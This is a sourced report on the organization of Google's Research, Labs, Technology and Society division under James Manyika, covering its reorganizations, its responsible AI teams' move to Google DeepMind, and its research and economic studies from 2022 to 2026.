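# How Google's Research, Labs, Technology and Society division under James Manyika is organized

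## How the division was put together, 2022–2023

James Manyika is a senior vice president at Google who reports to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. His division, Research, Labs, Technology and Society, takes its name from his title. In August 2026 he led four groups, according to *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a biography on a website of the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Google Research does basic and applied computer science, Google Labs builds experimental AI products, a third group works on learning and sustainability, and Technology and Society, a smaller team, studies the wider effects of AI and develops Google's strategy on them. Manyika started in January 2022 with only Technology and Society. He took over Google Labs in February 2023 and Google Research, without its most famous team, that April.

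### Google and Alphabet at the start of 2022

Google belongs to a parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2022), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes the company as "a collection of businesses — the largest of which is Google". Alphabet reported all its businesses outside Google, such as the self-driving car company Waymo and the health company Verily, under the heading Other Bets. Pichai has run Google since 2015 and Alphabet as well since 2019.

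Alphabet had AI research both inside and outside Google. DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, was outside. Alphabet counted it among its Other Bets until the end of 2022, according to an earnings release quoted by 9to5Google (2023). DeepMind had made its name with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love reported for Bloomberg that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might never find a direct use in a Google product (*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023).

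Jeff Dean led Google Research, the laboratory inside Google. In January 2022, in *Themes from 2021 and Beyond*, Dean (2022) grouped its work into five themes: more capable general-purpose models, cheaper and faster machine learning (including Google's own AI chips), everyday features for users, applications in science, health and sustainability, and a better understanding of machine learning itself. The deep-learning team, Google Brain, was part of Google Research. Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng had started it with other engineers in 2011 at X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. The team's own page, Google Research's *Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives*, credited Brain with the software framework TensorFlow and the line of work that led to the transformer, the network design on which large language models are built.

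Alphabet therefore had two leading AI groups in separate parts of the company, and their work overlapped. Dean's survey of the largest language models of the day included both DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's GLaM, with 1.2 trillion.

When Manyika arrived, Kent Walker already ran Global Affairs, the organization that dealt with governments. He oversaw legal matters, government affairs, content policy and philanthropy, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's 2022 speaker biography, *Kent Walker*. He had also overseen the writing of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then chaired its Advanced Technology Review Council, so he was responsible for part of the company's AI oversight.

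### Manyika's appointment

Google hired Manyika in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of Technology and Society, reporting directly to Pichai. In a report by the technology site Protocol, reprinted by NewsDay (2022), a Google spokesperson described the work as "shaping and sharing" the company's view of how technology affects society, the economy and the planet. His subjects were the future of work, sustainability and the impact of AI. Consulting.us' *McKinsey partner James Manyika joins Google as head of tech and society* (2022) adds the digital economy and computing infrastructure. Google told Engadget that Manyika would work with outsiders as well as staff and concentrate on top-level, longer-term initiatives (*Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society*).

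Google was asking Manyika to keep working on much the same questions as in his previous job. Since 2009 he had chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's in-house think tank, which studies how technology affects productivity, labour markets and growth.

Protocol's reporter distinguished the post from the philanthropic jobs that other technology companies had created, such as Microsoft's head of Tech for Social Impact. Manyika was to examine how technology affects people's daily lives, while Walker kept responsibility for Google's philanthropy and government relations. The separation from lobbying was less clear in practice, because an executive who shares a company's views on AI with outsiders will eventually talk about regulation. Manyika did so in December 2022, when he told a Fortune conference that many in the industry "embrace regulation" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP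 says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). The clearest difference between the two jobs was that Walker ran the lobbying teams, though both men could easily end up addressing the same topics.

Manyika said at the same event that his job was "not so much to monitor" as to work with Google's teams to build useful technologies responsibly. A monitoring role would have been plausible, because Google had fired Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of its Ethical AI team and a critic of its language models, in 2020 and was still dealing with the dispute. But when Google announced his post, it did not announce any power to approve or stop products, or a laboratory. In its first year, Technology and Society was an advisory team whose leader had direct access to the chief executive.

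### Google Labs, February 2023

Labs was the first group added to Manyika's Technology and Society organization, because its head quit. On 8 February 2023 Clay Bavor, who had led Labs since November 2021, said he was leaving to found an AI company with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Google chose not to replace him. A spokesperson, Chris Pappas, told The Verge that the Labs team would move to Manyika's organization (Peters, *Google's head of VR is leaving to form an AI company*). 9to5Google's *Google AR head Clay Bavor leaving the company after 18 years* also reports that Labs' work on emerging technologies would move there.

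Manyika took over only part of what Bavor had run. Bavor's Labs had covered augmented reality, a video-chat booth called Project Starline and Area 120, an in-house incubator that had just had heavy layoffs. Google split off the augmented-reality work and gave much of it to Hiroshi Lockheimer, who ran its software platforms, and Rick Osterloh, who ran its devices. Manyika received the work of trying out new technologies.

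Alba and Love wrote on 20 April that Manyika had taken on Bavor's emerging-technology projects earlier in the year. Labs therefore joined the division before Google Research did, and by a separate decision. Pichai did not mention Labs in the memo that created most of the rest of the division.

### The April 2023 memo

DeepMind had meanwhile been moving closer to Google. From January 2023 Alphabet reported it under corporate costs instead of Other Bets, citing its "increasing collaboration" with the rest of the company. This accounting change left the two laboratories separate. But Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had worked for months to coordinate their efforts.

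On 20 April Pichai announced the result in a message to employees. Google published the message the same day under the title *Google DeepMind*, with Pichai's and Hassabis's names on it. Pichai made three changes.

The first concerned Google Brain, which left Google Research and merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis as chief executive. Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress than two. Alba and Love described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind while OpenAI's ChatGPT was setting the pace. DeepMind, which had been an Other Bet four months earlier, absorbed the best-known AI team inside Google. Hassabis also set up a Scientific Board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's research, and named five people, including Dean but not Manyika, to decide its membership.

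Pichai then made Dean Google's chief scientist, a new job in which he reported to Pichai and served both Google Research and Google DeepMind. His first task was to work on a series of large models that could handle several kinds of input, which became the Gemini family. Pichai called this an "elevated role", though Dean no longer led Google Research. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams.

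That left the rest of Google Research in need of someone to report to, and Pichai chose Manyika. The organization would continue its work in "areas such as" these:

- algorithms and theory
- privacy and security
- quantum computing
- health
- climate and sustainability
- responsible AI

It would report to Manyika "along with his existing Tech & Society teams". Pichai's wording shows that the list only gives examples. He named research fields, not teams, and gave no headcounts, so the memo does not show which groups other than Brain moved.

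### What the change meant

Before April 2023 Manyika mainly gave advice. Afterwards he was also responsible for laboratories working on quantum computers and medical AI, with research staff who had no particular connection to the questions Google had hired him to study. Google has not explained why it combined the two roles. One plausible reason is that Dean was giving up the management job and Manyika, who was already on Pichai's leadership team and involved in the merger talks, was available to take it. Several of the fields on the list, including climate and health, also suited an executive whose job covered technology's benefits to society.

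The Google Research he took over had lost the main responsibility for general-purpose models to Google DeepMind. Of the five themes in Dean's review, this was the one that mattered most to Google's competition with OpenAI. Google Research kept the applications in science, health and sustainability. It also kept some model-building teams until April 2024, when Pichai moved them to Google DeepMind in another memo, *Building for our AI future*.

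The merger put Google's responsible AI researchers, including the group that Marian Croak had led inside Google Research since 2021, in a different organization from the people building the largest models. Before that, they had shared an organization with Google Brain. Reporting to Manyika seems like a natural fit for them, since he was responsible for thinking about AI's effects on society.

### How outsiders can know the structure

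Google does not publish a full organization chart, so every statement about who reports to whom relies on partial sources that vary considerably in quality.

This report relies first on executives' memos, because Pichai decides the reporting lines directly below him and a published memo gives his own words and a date. However, he writes selectively about what is changing and puts it in a good light, as with Dean's "elevated role". *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for Google DeepMind and Dean's departure but did not mention Manyika's division. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed there, because Pichai had also left out Labs in April 2023.

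Alphabet's financial filings are at least as trustworthy, and they establish the date DeepMind stopped being an Other Bet. But they divide the company by financial segment, which is too coarse to show who runs a research team.

Press reports that name a source inside the company are the next most reliable. The evidence for the Labs move is one on-the-record statement by a spokesperson, supported by Alba and Love's later report. Anonymous sources deserve more caution, but without them the public would have only Pichai's version of Dean's new job. Reporters also simplify details, as when Alba and Love wrote that Manyika would take over "as head of Google Research", while Pichai had written only that Google Research would report to Manyika. The distinction matters because by April 2024 Yossi Matias was leading Google Research day to day, under Manyika.

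Official biographies are the best guide to a person's current scope, but most are undated, so they rarely show when it changed. They also differ slightly on Manyika's title. Google's *James Manyika*, his author page on the company blog, gives it as "SVP, Research, Labs, Technology & Society", while the ITU calls him "President" of the same four areas. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James M. Manyika* uses both titles, which suggests that senior vice president is his rank and president is the name of his post.

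Team pages are the least reliable source on where a team sits, because nobody has to update them when it moves. An archived copy of Google Brain's page from 3 May 2023 still describes the team as "now part of Google Research", two weeks after Pichai announced its merger with DeepMind. A reader who found only that page would have placed Brain in Google Research instead of Google DeepMind.

Outside charts can have the same fault. The Information, a technology news site, sells a chart of 200 Google executives with an update date of 2 January 2026. Its public summary still includes an executive for the social impacts of technology among the direct reports Pichai gained in "the last year and a half", and compares the chart with one from May 2021. The description fits Manyika in 2022 or early 2023, so the summary is probably about three years older than the update date. The names in the paid chart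 may well be current, but the update date doesn't prove that they are.

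## The responsible AI group and its move to Google DeepMind, 2021–2024

The responsible AI researchers who came under Manyika in April 2023 belonged to the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology group (RAI-HCT). Google had created it two years earlier to calm a dispute with its own AI ethics researchers. In April 2024, Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, but some of the researchers seem to have stayed.

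### Why Google created the group

The dispute began in December 2020 over a paper that Gebru and her team wanted to publish on the ethical problems of large language models. Google executives told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said that Google then fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Two weeks after her departure, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands that included new leadership. In January 2021, Google locked Margaret Mitchell, the Ethical AI team's other leader, out of its network.

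On 18 February 2021 Google put the Ethical AI team and its other fairness teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Most members of the new group already worked at Google on machine learning, computer vision, language and fairness products. Croak was an engineering vice president best known for her work on internet telephony, and at the time she was responsible for keeping Google's services running reliably. A few days after Gebru left, Croak had moderated a meeting between two research executives, Jeff Dean and Megan Kacholia, and the researchers and Black employees who objected to what had happened.

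A person familiar with the change told Grant and Bass that Kacholia, who had dismissed Gebru, no longer oversaw the researchers. But Croak reported to Dean, so Dean remained the senior executive in charge.

Google's announcement, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), presented the group as a new center of expertise and did not mention Gebru. Croak acknowledged the conflict in her field. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked, and said she wanted people to have that conversation more diplomatically.

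Within days of the reorganization, Google fired Mitchell, who had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). After the departure of "a prominent researcher", evidently Gebru, Google also revised how it reviews research papers and had human resources specialists check some sensitive exits, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021).

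Croak still reported to Dean in September 2022, according to *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN* (Kahn, 2022). Manyika, then eight months into his job, told Kahn that Gebru's exit could perhaps "have been handled differently".

### Researchers and reviewers

Google had another responsible AI team, Responsible Innovation. Jen Gennai, who co-wrote Google's AI Principles, founded it in 2018. Her team wrote policy and checked projects against the Principles, while Croak's group did research and built tools.

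*Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), a company interview with Croak and Gennai, put the combined size of their teams at more than 200 people. Jana, who worked for Gennai, did not say how many were on each team. Croak described responsible AI as the "technical realization" of the Principles, covering fairness, transparency, robustness and privacy. Gennai stressed repeatable processes and a governance structure for accountability. Her staff included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers.

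The interview includes an example of how they worked together. Google's translation researchers had built a dataset for studying gender bias. Gennai's reviewers checked it against the Principles and recommended publishing a data card, a short standard document on how a dataset was made and tested. Croak's team had designed the data card format, and one of the format's designers helped produce this card.

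*Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023), a slide deck by a director in Croak's group, describes the review procedure. Reviewers gathered information and consulted experts, then weighed the scale, severity and likelihood of harm against the benefits. The product team adjusted its plans, and hard cases went to more senior people. A final decision could serve as a precedent.

Google had carried out thousands of these reviews since 2019, according to its post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. The post describes the review as something a team "can request" before launch, so it sounds less compulsory than the word "governance" implies.

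The two teams were also in different parts of the company. In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). An undated conference biography, Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, places the team in Global Affairs, Kent Walker's organization. Both could be true if the compliance office was part of Global Affairs. Neither source places Responsible Innovation under Manyika, so of the two teams, only Croak's left his division in 2024.

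### The teams inside RAI-HCT

A slide that Meier-Hellstern presented in February 2023 divides RAI-HCT into broad areas: foundational machine learning research, AI for social good, human-computer interaction, responsible technologies and sociotechnical research (the study of technology together with the society that uses it). It also lists product management, program management and user experience. Most of the team names used in publications are not on the slide.

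Those names come from nine posts that Google published on its research blog between March 2023 and January 2024. Most are titled *Responsible AI at Google Research*, followed by a team or topic. Five of the posts cover the teams below. Others cover AI for Social Good, PAIR (which studies how people and AI work together), and a team working on fairness in machine perception.

**The Impact Lab** studied how AI affects human rights and people's economic position. Its leader, Smith-Loud (2023), listed six members, including herself. Its main project was the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, which brought in outside experts on education, law and social justice from organizations such as PolicyLink, a nonprofit, and the Othering and Belonging Institute at Berkeley. The experts met Google's researchers in workshops that produced results ranging from case studies to test questions designed to make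 a model fail.

**Technology, AI, Society and Culture** (TASC) was larger. Wilcox (2023) thanked 15 contributors from the team, with backgrounds ranging from computer science to urban science. The team studied how AI systems treat different cultures and communities. It also studied the people who label training data, who often disagree for good reasons. Its work included the Data Cards Playbook, a guide to help developers document their own datasets.

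**Context in AI Research** (CAIR) first worked on health. It looked for models that do well on test data but fail in a new setting, for example because a model that reads medical images has learned to rely on the patient's age. Heller (2023) described Healthsheets, a documentation format that the team developed with clinicians, lawyers and ethicists because privacy law alone does not ensure that people collect health data ethically. The team also built MS Signals, a prototype phone app for people with multiple sclerosis.

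**The user experience team** was closest to products. It worked with PAIR and Google Labs on MakerSuite, a tool launched in 2023 that let people without machine learning experience build prototypes with a language model. MakerSuite later became Google AI Studio. Çakmakli (2024) also described the team's work with the sociologist Ellis Monk on a skin tone scale, which Google used in Search and Photos to check that image features work for people of all complexions.

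**Building Responsible AI Data and Solutions** (BRAIDS) did adversarial testing, which means feeding a model inputs likely to make it misbehave. The team used language models to write many of the test inputs and grade many of the answers, and left the ambiguous cases to people (Meier-Hellstern, 2023). Because raters disagree about what is safe, the team also published DICES, a dataset of how people of different backgrounds judged the same conversations. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) cites research in which South Asian women were 53% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as safe.

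RAI-HCT therefore did different kinds of work rather than acting as a single ethics board. Some of it, such as the adversarial testing, was useful mainly to people about to release a model, while other work, such as the Roundtable, was closer to social science and did not depend on any particular model. This matters for judging the 2024 move because only the first kind of work clearly benefits from being next to the model builders.

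### The breakup of Responsible Innovation

Google broke up Gennai's team in early 2024. Digital Watch, a news site on digital policy, reported in *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* that Gennai left suddenly and 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, the central team that deals with product safety and abuse. The site places Trust and Safety within Global Affairs, so if Gennai's conference biography is right, most of her staff changed teams without leaving Walker's organization.

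Digital Watch reported that employees questioned whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Their worry was reasonable, because Responsible Innovation had existed to apply the AI Principles, and it had lost its founder and its separate identity just as Google was rushing to release generative AI products.

Pichai gave Google's explanation that April, writing that the company had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in AI testing. He did not name Responsible Innovation, but the timing and destination match that team's move. He said the change made it clearer who was accountable for what. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. Both promises concern product testing and leave open who would now tell a team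 that its project conflicted with the Principles.

Some of the expertise survived. Jana, who worked for Gennai in 2022, now heads AI research and standards for Trust and Safety, according to Google Research's *Reena Jana*. Gennai became a consultant who trains company leaders, according to GetPodcast's *Jen Gennai leading in AI’s human era*.

### The April 2024 memo

Pichai gave this explanation in a longer message to staff, *Building for our AI future*, in which he moved three sets of teams out of Google Research.

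| What moved | New home | Pichai's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in Google Research that build models | Google DeepMind | To put work that needs a lot of computing power in one place, and give product teams one place to go for models |
| Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To bring them closer to where Google builds and scales its models |
| Google Research teams for computational photography and on-device intelligence | Platforms and Devices | To combine AI expertise with hardware and software |

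Pichai created the new Platforms and Devices group by merging the Android and Chrome group with the group that made Google's devices, and put Rick Osterloh in charge. In the last part of the memo, he told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

The memo also defined what was left. Pichai gave Google Research a "clear and distinct mandate" in three areas:

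- computing systems, including quantum computing
- foundational machine learning and algorithms
- applied science and society

Yossi Matias would lead Google Research and report to Manyika, who also kept Google Labs and Technology and Society. A year earlier, Pichai had listed responsible AI among the fields Google Research would continue to work on. Responsible AI was not one of its three areas in 2024, although "society" remained.

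Pichai's reason for moving the responsible AI teams is good but incomplete. Before the 2023 merger, Croak's group prepared benchmarks and analyses of social impact for large models such as PaLM and Imagen while those models were in development (Croak, 2023, *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*). The merger separated the testers from the model builders, and the 2024 move reunited them, this time under Demis Hassabis.

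The move made researchers who study the harms of large models somewhat less independent, because they would now work for the executive responsible for making those models succeed. This was not entirely new, since Dean had overseen both Google Brain and the Ethical AI team when Gebru left. That precedent is not reassuring, because the dispute that led to RAI-HCT was about a paper criticizing technology Google was building. From April 2023 until the April 2024 memo, the responsible AI researchers were under a senior vice president who was not in charge of the flagship models.

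### What stayed in Google Research

Pichai wrote of "Responsible AI teams in Research" without naming a team or giving a number. Several web pages suggest that parts of RAI-HCT never left Research, but many of those pages are old.

The group's page, Google Research's *Responsible AI*, was still online in August 2026 and described RAI-HCT's mission in the present tense. The dated papers it features are all from 2019 to 2022, and one lists Gebru and Mitchell as authors. Google Research's *RAI-HCT Highlights*, the blog's index of the group's posts, ends in January 2024, three months before the memo. Google's author page for Gennai, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, still describes her as running a team that Google has broken up.

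The better evidence dates from after April 2024 and concerns individuals. Sunipa Dev, a member of TASC in 2023, was a senior research scientist at Google Research in 2025, according to MIT Technology Review's *Sunipa Dev*. Davani and Prabhakaran, also from TASC, published their work on Google Research's blog ten months after the memo. Their post is weaker evidence because it names no team, and publishing on the blog doesn't show that they worked for Google Research.

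The evidence of continuation is strongest for the Impact Lab. Google I/O's *Jamila Smith-Loud*, a speaker page for the company's May 2024 conference, lists her as a research manager for responsible AI at Google Research, though that description may have been written before the move. But the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud*, a biography that was online in March 2026, calls her head of the Impact Lab at Google Research and says she leads a team of sociotechnical researchers. The biography is undated, but her title in it differs from those she had in 2023 and May 2024, which suggests that it is more recent.

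Google most likely moved only part of the group, transferring the teams whose work was tied to building and testing models and leaving some of the social researchers where they were, under the heading of "applied science and society". This is a guess, but it would fit both the memo and the later biographies. There is no comparable evidence for where CAIR, BRAIDS or the user experience team ended up.

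Any responsible AI group that remains in Google Research no longer speaks for the company on the subject. Laurie Richardson, vice president of Trust and Safety, and Helen King, vice president of responsibility at Google DeepMind, wrote the foreword to Google's 2026 report on responsible AI, according to AI Magazine (2026). Pichai sent the responsibility teams to these two organizations in 2024.

Croak's position is unclear because three pages from 2026 give her three different titles. NCWIT, an American nonprofit for women in computing, calls her "Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML" in its profile *Marian Rogers Croak*, but its announcement of her 2026 award says she is currently vice president of Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology. The website Black Engineer calls her a vice president of engineering in *Marian Croak and fellow innovators honored*, though that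 may just be her rank.

The first title is the most informative. Award announcements often reuse old biographies, and the title in this one matches Google's author page *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, whose featured story is a retrospective on 2022. The first title can't have been copied from that page because it includes "Foundational ML." It also drops "responsible AI" and adds a field that Pichai left with Google Research, so Croak may have stayed there with a changed group while the responsible AI teams went to Google DeepMind. But Google DeepMind also does basic machine learning research, and none of the three pages from 2026 shows which of the two organizations she works in.

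## What the division contains in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 Manyika's official biographies still listed Google Research, Google Labs and Technology and Society, which Pichai's April 2024 memo had left under him, and added teams for learning and sustainability. Google Research publishes enough to show what it does in each field. Less is public about Technology and Society's work, and much of what is public is economic research that it shares with Google's chief economist and Google DeepMind.

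### The list of units

The biographies agree on Research and Labs but differ on the rest. The ITU biography treats "Learning & Sustainability" as one group. *Dr. James Manyika*, from the annual report of XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions, lists Google Learning and Google Sustainability separately and includes Technology and Society only in Manyika's title. Both biographies are undated, and neither names who leads Learning or Sustainability. The differences probably come from shortening the same list in different ways, not from a reorganization.

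Labs lets people outside Google try its experimental products. In May 2026, for example, it began offering researchers three prototypes from a program called Gemini for Science, according to The Deep View, an AI newsletter. XPRIZE describes Learning's aim as "helping everyone in the world learn anything in the world". Sustainability is the least documented of the groups. Manyika's job has included sustainability since 2022. Google published its 11th annual environmental report in June 2026, according to Google's *Latest news*, but that notice does not connect the report with Manyika's team.

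Learning and Sustainability also overlap with Google Research, which has its own education and climate projects. A project's subject alone therefore doesn't show which of Manyika's groups runs it.

### Google Research

The 2024 memo gave Yossi Matias's organization three areas, one of which, applied science and society, has turned out to be very broad. *Google Research 2025* (Matias, 2025) covers topics from database software to brain mapping. Neither this review nor Google Research's profile of him, *Yossi Matias*, gives a headcount for the organization. The profile's figure of more than 2,500 staff is for Google's whole center in Israel, which Matias founded.

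**Machine learning and algorithms.** Google Research lost its model-building teams in 2024 but still works on making Google's models cheaper and more accurate. In one of its techniques, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several words ahead and a large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write every word. The group also builds specialized models such as TimesFM, which forecasts how a quantity will change over time. By December 2025, customers of two Google database products were sending TimesFM hundreds of millions of queries a month.

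**Computing systems and quantum computing.** In 2025 Google's Willow quantum chip ran an algorithm called Quantum Echoes 13,000 times faster than the best conventional algorithm on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The algorithm offers a new way to interpret measurements of how atoms in a molecule interact. Matias says this work brings future applications in drug design and fusion energy closer. The organization's work on ordinary computing includes LAVA, a data center scheduler that keeps updating its estimate of how long each task will run.

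**Science.** Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes scientific software. A language model proposes programs, the system scores each one, and a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. In a 2026 paper in Nature, ERA found 40 new methods for analyzing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast. ERA works only on problems where a computer can score the answer, which excludes much of science.

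**Health.** AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. Between April and November 2025, 98 patients talked to it before an urgent appointment and then saw their doctor. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they noted one hallucination. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 cases. The study, published in The Lancet in 2026, had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care.

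**Climate and Earth data.** Google's flood forecasts covered more than 2 billion people in 150 countries by the end of 2025. A newer system, the Planetary Prediction Engine, collects geographic data and builds a forecasting model in response to a plain-language question. In five weekly forecasts during the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it identified 15 of the 18 health zones (83%) that the disease newly reached. The best public model identified about 73%, or roughly two fewer zones.

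**Education.** Learn Your Way, which Google released through Labs, turns a textbook into several formats with interactive quizzes. It uses LearnLM, a family of models tuned for teaching. In Google's 2025 study, students who used Learn Your Way scored 11 percentage points higher on retention tests.

**Culture and behavior.** Google Research still studies how AI treats people from different places, as some of its responsible AI teams did before 2024. A 2026 paper tested 32 models on 2,156 questions in 12 languages. The questions were about facts that vary by place, such as laws and measurements, but did not name a place. The models tended to give the American answer even when the question was not in English, and models trained to follow instructions did this more than their untuned versions.

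Manyika co-authored the ERA, AMIE and Ebola forecasting papers. This suggests that his role in Google Research is more than administrative, though it doesn't show how much of the work he did.

### Technology and Society

At least two people besides Manyika have public titles in Technology and Society, his original team. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is its chief technology officer. Scott Strand is its head of "StratOps and Special Projects", though Axios' *Google* (2026) calls him an economist on the team. Andrew Kim is a senior director whose title names the whole division, so he may work across all of it.

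Agüera y Arcas also founded Paradigms of Intelligence (Pi), which does basic research on AI and related subjects such as evolution and artificial life. In one paper, he and his colleagues let random computer programs interact in an environment with no goal, and self-copying programs tended to appear. A 2026 paper co-written by Manyika examines AI agents in situations where each would gain by betraying the other. Classical game theory predicts that both will betray, but agents that planned well settled on cooperation. The paper attributes this to each agent treating its own decision as evidence of what a similar partner will decide.

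Pi probably belongs to Technology and Society, since Pi's founder is a senior executive there. But his Google Research profile, *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, lists both roles without connecting the groups. If Pi is part of Technology and Society, the team now has the laboratory it lacked in 2022.

The team contributes to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, which publishes studies of how AI affects work and growth and brings in outside economists. In July 2026 the program released ATLAS, a study of about 15 million interactions with Gemini and with AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search. Iscenko and Strand (2026) reported in *Understanding the AI economy* that people used these tools for work in 68% of occupations, which together account for 90% of US employment. In a typical job, however, they used AI for only about 21% of the tasks. More than 86% of all interactions were unrelated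 to work.

Zanna Iscenko and Strand led the study behind the full report, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). Their by-lines place Iscenko in the Chief Economist's Office and Strand in Technology and Society, but a footnote lists both under the research program, so the program seems to draw staff from separate offices. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, co-wrote the report, which does not make him part of Technology and Society, and the by-lines don't show whether he reports to Manyika.

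ATLAS's most reassuring finding is that fewer than 10% of work interactions involving non-routine thinking, such as design or testing hypotheses, fully automated a task. But Iscenko and Strand acknowledge that the data leave out Google's business products and agentic coding, in which AI writes and runs software largely by itself. Automation is probably most common there, so the true share across Google's products could be considerably higher.

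### The survey of scientists

Two months later several of the same people published a study of how scientists use AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three kinds of evidence:

- the ATLAS interactions, which they filtered to find scientific work
- citation data on more than 2,600 specialized AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather
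- a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom

They sorted all three with a list of scientific tasks from MIT's FutureTech research group. To find the scientists in the ATLAS data, they removed personal and educational conversations, kept the occupations where research is concentrated, and then used another classifier to exclude people in those occupations who were not doing science.

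Nearly half of the scientists in the survey used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They used specialized models about as much as coding assistants. They used language models for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialized models to make predictions and generate data in a particular field.

The time savings moved the delays to later stages of research. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) writes that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists also reported substantial time spent checking AI output and a shift toward safer research questions. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still limited by tasks AI may not yet do well. Laboratory experiments are the obvious example.

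The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool. The figure is also weak evidence of whether they think AI is good for science. In a poll of 1,907 scientists by the journal Nature, 48% felt negative about AI and 30% positive, and more thought it was harming research (31%) than helping it (23%), according to BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026). The two surveys are compatible, because a scientist can save a day a week and still dislike what AI is doing to journals and peer review. Almost 60% of those in Nature's poll believed they would fall behind without AI tools, which would explain why people who dislike the technology use it.

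The paper lists its Google authors outside DeepMind simply as "Google". The ATLAS footnote places four of them, including Codreanu and Strand, in the AI & Economy Research Program. Two of the study's three leaders, Alex Imas and Juan Mateos-Garcia, work at Google DeepMind, so it would be wrong to call it a Technology and Society study. Manyika is the last of its 18 authors.

### How outside partnerships work

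In joint research projects, Google usually supplies the AI, and its partners supply equipment, local knowledge or a way to reach people. FireSat is a planned network of more than 50 satellites that will look for wildfires as small as a classroom. Google Research developed it with the nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance, the Moore Foundation and the satellite company Muon Space, and the first satellite was launched in 2025. Matias does not say who paid for what. On 7 July 2026, Google announced three new satellites for fighting wildfires, presumably for the same network.

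The monsoon project in India had a clearer division of labor. Google provided NeuralGCM, its weather and climate model. Its partners, the University of Chicago and India's agriculture ministry, used the model to send forecasts to 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide what to plant and when.

Grants work differently, since Google provides money or computing power and the academics do the research. Google has several programs of this kind:

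| Program | What Google provides | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Academic Research Awards | Funding and mentorship | 143 researchers at 87 institutions in the first round, October 2024 |
| Digital Futures Project | $15 million from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, in one round | Think tanks and universities |
| AI & Economy Researchers Program | $100,000 each, computing resources and early access to new models | Economists and management scholars |
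| Technology & Society Visiting Fellows | A place to work with Google's teams | David Autor of MIT, 2025–27 |

The award figures come from *Introducing the first Google Academic Research Award winners* (Gardner and Grainger, 2024), and the $15 million figure comes from Google's *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*. The economists' grants are "unrestricted", and recipients lead "independent inquiries", according to Google's *AI and economy researchers*. Much of this money comes from Google.org, and Kent Walker was responsible for Google's philanthropy in 2022. Manyika's division may therefore be helping to shape a research program whose funding is partly overseen by another executive.

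Autor is the closest of these academics to Google. He is one of the best-known economists studying technology and jobs, and he became head of his department in 2026, according to his CV (MIT Economics, 2026). He is using his three-year fellowship to study when AI replaces expertise and when it makes experts more useful. He and Diane Coyle of Cambridge, one of the program's outside advisers, contributed to the ATLAS report.

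Google and MIT FutureTech, its co-author on the survey of scientists, also hosted the AI for the Economy Forum in Washington for policymakers, business leaders, labor experts and academics. Google's *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* shows that the company used the event to promote its research program and grants.

### Can this research be independent?

Google sells AI for the workplace, so it benefits if research finds that AI mostly helps workers and rarely replaces them, which is roughly what ATLAS found. All of the report's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. The survey of scientists has 18 authors, 15 of whom are affiliated with one or the other.

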